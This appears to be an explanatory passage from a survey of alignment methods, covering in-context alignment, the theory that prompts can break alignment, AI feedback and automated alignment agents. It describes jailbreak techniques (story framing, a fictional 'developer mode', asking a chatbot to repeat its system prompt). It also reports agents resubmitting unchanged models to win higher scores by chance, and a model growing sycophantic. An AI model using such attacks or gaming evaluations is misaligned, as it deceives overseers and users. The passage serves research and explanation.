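Three example answers without any questions worked almost as well as the full prompt, which suggests that the model was mostly copying a style. With six examples, pairing each answer with the next question cut the score from 7.81 to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1, apparently because the model had picked up the pattern that answers don't match questions.

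Well-chosen examples make a prompt less fragile. Lin and colleagues swapped their three examples for three others and got nearly the same average score for Mistral 7B (4.64 instead of 4.63). So a developer can use different examples, as long as they are good and match the developer's questions. The opening paragraph of rules mattered much less. Removing it made no significant difference on MT-Bench, which doesn't measure safety, where the rules might matter more.

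URIAL's results also depend partly on the settings for choosing tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 for first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. More random settings made the base model much worse without URIAL, and the most random settings also hurt it with URIAL. The trained version stayed about equally good throughout, so training gives a developer a more dependable model.

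### Using examples to choose between answers

A prompt can also help a model select among its own answers. *In-context DPO* builds on the fact, used in direct preference optimisation, that a trained model and its reference model together imply a score for any answer. Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, replaced the trained model with a base model that has good examples in its prompt, and the reference model with the same base model without them:

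score = ln π(answer | examples, question) − ln π(answer | question)

The prompted model writes several answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the examples make answer A eight times as probable and answer B only twice as probable, the method picks A, even if B is more probable both with and without the examples. A refined version puts bad examples in the second prompt, which otherwise has none, so that the score measures how much more an answer resembles the good examples than the bad ones.

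On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, the basic method had a higher win rate than URIAL with all three models: 10.0% against 5.4% for the first Llama model, 18.7% against 7.0% for Llama 2, and 26.5% against 21.9% for Mistral. The two methods used different examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring step. In a test on prompts from HH-RLHF that does isolate it, examples alone raised Llama 2's average reward from −31 to 57, and choosing the best-scoring answer added only another 5 points. The other two models showed much the same pattern. The scoring step is useful, but around nine tenths of the gain in reward came from the examples.

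Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on 1.4 million human comparisons, wrote those examples. When Song and colleagues used the dataset's raw answers instead, Llama 2's reward fell from 62 to −16, close to the −12 that the raw answers received. With examples from GPT-3.5, the reward was 54, although GPT-3.5's own answers scored higher than Llama 2 Chat's. A prompt can pass on the results of feedback training at very little expense, but only after someone has paid to train a model that way.

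The developer also pays to process the prompt with every call. A million calls with URIAL include about a billion tokens of the same prompt. Lin and colleagues point out that the developer can store most of the computation for the prompt because it never changes. The prompt still takes up room that the user's documents might need, however. With in-context DPO, the model must also write several answers and evaluate each one without the examples. These methods may be cheaper than training for a company with few users, but probably not for one with millions.

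### Asking a model not to be prejudiced

URIAL's opening paragraph forbids racist and sexist answers, and system prompts often contain similar rules. Such rules can reduce open abuse. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which prompts made models less toxic. Safety ratings also rose sharply with URIAL, from 1.57 to 4.29 for Llama 2 7B. But the test used malicious requests, and a model that refuses those can still treat job applicants unequally.

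How well an instruction works depends on the leaning the model already has. In survey experiments by Liu and colleagues, an overriding instruction in the prompt changed most answers from politically neutral models but almost none from models trained to lean Republican. Those models were small and had deliberately been given strong leanings, so the near-total failure is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

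Instructions are more likely to work when the model can already produce the answer a developer wants but gives it too rarely. In the Community Alignment project, asking for diverse values made traditional answers much more common, so the model could evidently already produce them. Eliciting a viewpoint that hardly appeared in the training text would be much harder, unless the prompt described it in detail.

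Covert prejudice is even harder to fix with instructions. A model told to treat everyone equally is given only one applicant's letter and can't check what it would have recommended for the same letter in another dialect. A developer can remove names and other clues to the applicant's background before giving the letter to the model. This seems safer than relying on the model to ignore those clues when they are irrelevant to the decision. But dialect affects the wording of the whole letter, so it is much harder to remove than a name.

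### The same ability helps attackers

Millière argues that prompts are an unreliable safeguard because attackers can exploit what makes language models useful, their ability to learn a new task from the prompt without further training. The developer's rules and the user's message reach the model as one stretch of text, so the user can add instructions that compete with the developer's. Some attackers ask for a story in which a character explains how to do something dangerous. Others describe a fictional "developer mode" that needs unfiltered answers for debugging.

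Feedback training doesn't remove the problem, and in one respect it makes it worse. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions, including those from attackers. Users have even got chatbots to reveal their system prompts by asking them to repeat everything above the request. Millière concludes that aligning models is intrinsically difficult without severely undermining what they can do.

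Examples, like instructions, can mislead a model. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful examples from one narrow subject in a prompt can cause misalignment on other subjects, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Unlike fine-tuning, the examples leave the model's weights unchanged, so the misalignment does not persist in a new conversation unless the same examples are in it. The risk is greatest for systems that carry text from one task to the next.

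Millière's examples show that models could be misdirected in 2023, and his explanation makes it plausible that new attacks will keep appearing, but neither shows that misdirection is unavoidable. A model can learn from context without giving all of it the same authority. Developers can train it to rank their own instructions above a user's and to treat instructions inside a pasted document as mere text. Such training may be unreliable, but his argument doesn't rule out large improvements with only a modest loss of usefulness.

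One version of the trade-off is unavoidable. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses of a drug and somebody pretending to be a nurse can send exactly the same message, so a model that sees only the text must either help both or refuse both. Better training can't fix this, though a hospital could by checking who is logged in. Most attacks are easier to recognise than this one, because putting a request for bomb-making instructions inside a story doesn't change what the user is asking for.

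### How a few sentences can outweigh training

Wolf and colleagues tried to prove that prompts can always break a certain kind of alignment. They treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P(text) = α · P_bad(text) + (1 − α) · P_good(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad writer before the model has read anything. Alignment training makes α small. A prompt then changes the odds between the two writers according to how well each one explains it:

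new odds of the bad writer = old odds × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

Suppose the bad writer's initial weight, α, is one in a million, and each sentence in an attacker's prompt is 20 times as probable from the bad writer as from the good one. Four such sentences multiply the odds by 160,000, which gives the bad writer a weight of about 14%. A fifth raises it to 76% and a sixth to 98%. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only two or three more sentences to reach the same weight.

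The general result gives a prompt length that is sure to be enough. Let g be the average gain per sentence in the logarithm of the odds (the paper calls it β, which here already stands for the KL penalty). If every text has a behaviour score from −1 to 1 and the bad writer's average is never above γ, then some prompt of about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / g

sentences pulls the whole model's average below γ + ε. With α at one in a million, a gain of ln 20 per sentence and ε at 0.1, this comes to about six sentences.

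Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for three common defences. A protective system prompt makes the attacker write more, but the extra length grows only in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker has to outweigh those too. Best-of-N adds ln N / g sentences to the attack, which is less than one sentence for N = 16 in the example above.

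The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the original with text the copy had written. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the original's behaviour would turn negative after about three. It turned negative at roughly that point, though some answers still showed attempts to avoid negative behaviour. Llama's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Each sentence shifted the base model only a fifth as far as it shifted the chat model. From this, the researchers conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

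### What the theorem needs to be true

The proof shows that a prompt that breaks the model must exist, but only under certain assumptions about the two writers. The bad writer has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and the two have to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. The results for system prompts and conversations need further conditions, such as a limit on how much the gain varies from one piece of text to another.

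A real model may not contain such a writer, even if it sometimes behaves badly. If a model's next sentence has at most a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before, then no prompt can raise that chance above 1%, and the theorem can't apply to it. Such a model breaks the assumption that the bad writer persists, because a run of ten harmful sentences would have a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁰, and the probability of longer runs would soon fall below any fixed α. The paper's summary refers to any behaviour with "a finite probability of being exhibited", within the limits of the framework, but a finite probability alone is not enough for the theorem to apply.

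Nobody has built a model with that guarantee, and the Llama experiment suggests that at least one aligned model behaved much like the mixture. The example shows that developers would have to train a model to return to good behaviour after bad text, as Qi and colleagues did with a few hundred recovery examples. Their training made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all.

Also, the theorem only shows that a prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues found theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which anyone can do if the weights are public but not if the model is closed. People find attacks on closed models by other means, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Limiting prompt length could in principle help, but a limit of three to six sentences would be far too short for ordinary use.

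The proof does not cover some defences, such as a separate filter that can reject every answer. Best-of-N always returns one of the N answers, even if all of them are harmful. A filter may make mistakes or be vulnerable to attacks of its own, and it will sometimes block harmless answers, but an attacker who gets the language model to produce harmful answers still has to get them past the filter.

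## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

Anthropic's early assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The company traced this to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote about ten principles and had a language model apply them, instead of following the usual remedy of rewriting the crowdworkers' instructions and buying new labels. The paper introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", and Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

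### From written principles to labels

The method starts with a model trained with ordinary human feedback only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks this model for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. The model then gets a fixed prompt to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After another prompt to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers repeated the critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and used the final versions for supervised fine-tuning.

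The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request. A judging model is given both answers and a principle, and picks the better answer as in a multiple-choice question. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the labels.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harmfulness. But the researchers had told the crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older labels had rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers therefore judged the older assistants by a standard that their training had worked against.

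People still wrote the principles and the harmful requests, and they supplied all the labels for helpfulness. A developer could then change a principle and relabel the data without hiring anyone. Ten principles are also short enough for outsiders to read and understand, unlike tens of thousands of separate choices. But the principles don't fully determine the labels, because a model picking the less harmful answer relies on what it has learned about harm, partly from earlier human feedback. Bai and colleagues also admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

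### What the cheaper labels achieve

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on three tasks, once with existing human labels and once with labels from the largest PaLM 2. The labeling model first explained which of two answers was better. The researchers then used the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the label, so a label could be 60:40 instead of a vote for one answer. Human evaluators assessed the results.

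| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which explains some of the improvement. Adjusting for length lowers the figures in the first row to 61% and 59%.

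Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate is what it would have cost to have GPT-4 read each pair twice and explain its choice. The human estimate applies Google Cloud's annotation rate to 304 words of reading. Neither includes the cost of setting up the work. Lambert's 2026 prices are less than $0.01 for an AI label and $1 or more for a human one, which widens the gap from about elevenfold to at least a hundredfold. A million AI labels now cost less than $10,000, which a university group can afford.

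At these prices, a developer can also avoid labels going out of date. In another experiment, the judging model scored every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. With this method, the developer has to pay for a judgement on every answer the model writes in training.

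Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though AI labels do about as well in academic tests. He says nobody has studied whether human labels give finer control over a product. Average win rates could easily hide such a difference, along with any odd habits a model picks up from its AI judge.

### An error that never averages out

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels.

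Suppose people are evenly split on whether an answer should open with a compliment, and a judging model always overestimates support for compliments by ten percentage points. Its estimate will be 60%, however many labels the developer collects. With n independent and unbiased human labels, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

| Number of labels | Typical error of human labels (points) | Error of the judging model (points) |
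|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 10 |

The biased judge gives a better estimate than people do until there are more than 25 human labels. Those labels can come from different pairs of answers, because a reward model pools every pair in which the trait differs. A large dataset may contain thousands of labels that bear on compliments or length, so human labels give the better estimate for those traits. It may contain only a handful that bear on a rare point of tenancy law, where a competent judging model could well be more accurate.

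None of the preference in this example came from people, yet ten points matter a lot once training begins, because optimisation can turn a mild preference into a strong one.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues fits the rule. They averaged several judgements from the same model, whose explanations were generated with some randomness. Averaging sixteen judgements matched human choices about as well as averaging four, with a difference of no more than 0.4 points. Both did worse than a single judgement made without randomness, perhaps because the random explanations were poorer.

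Human labels have low bias only by comparison, though, because annotators share tastes, instructions and sometimes mistakes. If they share an error of four points, the typical error with 2,500 labels is about 4.1 points, and more labels cannot bring it below four. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasion made this kind of error, and Anthropic's principles corrected it. Researchers therefore have to check for each trait whether people or a model are more biased.

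Developers can cancel some biases if they know about them. When Lee and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the two orders removes most of this position bias, but the model has to label each pair twice. It doesn't reduce a preference for long or confident answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length or tone.

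### Judges that favour their own text

A judging model may also prefer its own writing. In an early test, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles and then judge pairs of summaries without being told where each summary came from.

Comparing two judges can reveal the bias without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would give its own summaries a 30% chance. In the experiment, the two figures added up to more than 100% for each pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair was favouring its own summaries. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when comparing them with human-written ones, though some of that preference may have been deserved.

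Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, and the versions that were better at this also favoured their own text more. Swapping the source labels on the summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in one of the two sets of articles, but made no clear difference in the other. The researchers think that recognition causes the preference, but accept that the correlation doesn't prove it.

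A model that writes better answers should prefer them when it acts as a judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated cases in which the judge's own answer was objectively better from cases in which it was worse, and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Strong models were wrong less often than weak ones, but they favoured their own answers more when they were wrong. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. AI labels are therefore least reliable on questions the judge can't answer, which may be where developers need feedback most.

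How much self-preference distorts preference training depends on which models wrote the answers. If the model being trained writes both answers and also judges them, self-preference doesn't consistently favour either one, though it might still reward the more typical answer and so reduce variety. If the answers come from different models, the labels can favour the judge's own model family and train other models to imitate its style. Using a judge from another company should help, but less so if both companies' models were trained on the same text or on each other's output.

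### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If a judging model labels most pairs correctly, a developer can save human labels for the rest, but must first find the pairs it gets wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model scored GPT-4o's preferred response only slightly higher than the other, or no higher, even though it had just been trained on that label. Such pairs often conflict with the pattern in the other labels, which suggests that GPT-4o mislabeled them.

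Human annotators relabelled a batch of these suspect pairs, and their labels replaced GPT-4o's. The procedure automatically reversed the labels on the most extreme cases, left out many of the uncertain ones, and counted each human label several times so that the far more numerous AI labels didn't outweigh them. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the latest reward model labelled the whole dataset.

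The human labels covered 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of a set of Reddit summaries. Agreement with the human reference labels on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% for the summaries. The researchers also trained language models with DPO on the different labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
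|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting the pairs mattered. Five rounds without any human labels raised agreement on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, as one would expect if the judge's errors were systematic.

The lead over fully human labels is less certain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons and the margin is only two or three points. The agreement rates also look too high for ordinary annotators. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels predicted only 76% of new helpfulness choices and 72% of new harmlessness choices in HH-RLHF. The reference labels in the *RLTHF* test were probably more consistent than the raw choices, so a developer who hires real annotators should expect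 a smaller gain.

Even so, AI feedback could save a lot of money. Human labels for a million pairs would cost $1 million at $1 each. Having humans label only 6% of the pairs would cost $60,000, and the AI labels would add less than $10,000. The pairs selected for human labeling are the hard ones and may need experts, but each human label would have to cost about $16 to cancel the saving.

### Scoring guides and tasks that a program can check

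A judging model can check an answer against each item in a rubric, a list of what a good answer to that prompt should contain, instead of giving one overall verdict. The weighted result becomes the reward. Developers have increasingly used rubrics since late 2024. In one recipe that Lambert reproduces, a language model writes 7 to 20 items for each science question with the help of a reference answer. An essential fact can earn up to five points, and a common mistake loses one or two. Lambert considers such rewards an established way to improve scientific reasoning and factuality.

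Scoring guides make the reasons for a reward visible, and padding earns nothing unless an item rewards it. But a guide can leave out part of what the user asked for. Lambert's example is a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world. The guide has ten items, including that there are exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. But no item requires the artefacts to be obscure, so an answer that included Tutankhamun's mask could get full marks. Another item, classed as a hard rule, is that the answer conveys "a sense of intrigue", which is a matter of taste and no easier to judge for being called a rule. When the same model writes and applies the guide, it can overlook the same thing both times.

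Tasks with checkable results don't need a judge, because a program can compare a number with the known answer or run code against tests. The program can't measure tact or political balance, or check whether a correct result came from sound reasoning. Such qualities can also get worse during this kind of training. For example, OLMo 3 increasingly agreed with users' opinions.

A program can catch some biases that annotators miss, for instance by submitting the same application letter to a model in two dialects and comparing the recommendations. But a model can be consistently wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which training a model for consistency reinforced misaligned tendencies it already had.

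### Agents that look for the repair

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic and in its fellows programme, automated the search for better training methods as well as the feedback. For each of ten failures, including sycophancy, social bias and deception, they ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results but weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from Claude or any larger model. The scoring program disqualified methods that significantly reduced general ability on three standard tests.

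The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, using the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

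According to Anthropic, the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Most of the methods were variations on published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which required no new human preference labels. But in separate runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

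For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips or the monitoring, while one human idea cost up to $1,200.

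However, the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The low price is easier to accept than the claim that the agents outperformed people, because the price doesn't depend on how good the human ideas were.

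The most ambitious test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, agents running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of around 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for much more than ten known failures. The agents had also optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation used for the final score.

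Given these results, repairing a known, measurable fault is probably becoming cheap. The results don't show that the repairs last, because nobody tested the models after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. The three ability tests could also have missed damage to other skills.

Monitoring found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported. But the same model, Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code beforehand and reviewed the suspected cheating afterwards, so the checks may have the same blind spots as the agents.

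In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research poses a greater danger when its results are hard to check. Even without deliberate sabotage, automated work could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because their results are easier to check, so their success doesn't answer this objection.

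In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that a similar agent reduced sycophancy, one kind of jailbreak and political bias, which wasn't among the ten failures. Before an agent can reduce political bias, someone has to decide which answers to a political question count as neutral, and people will disagree about that, much as annotators do.
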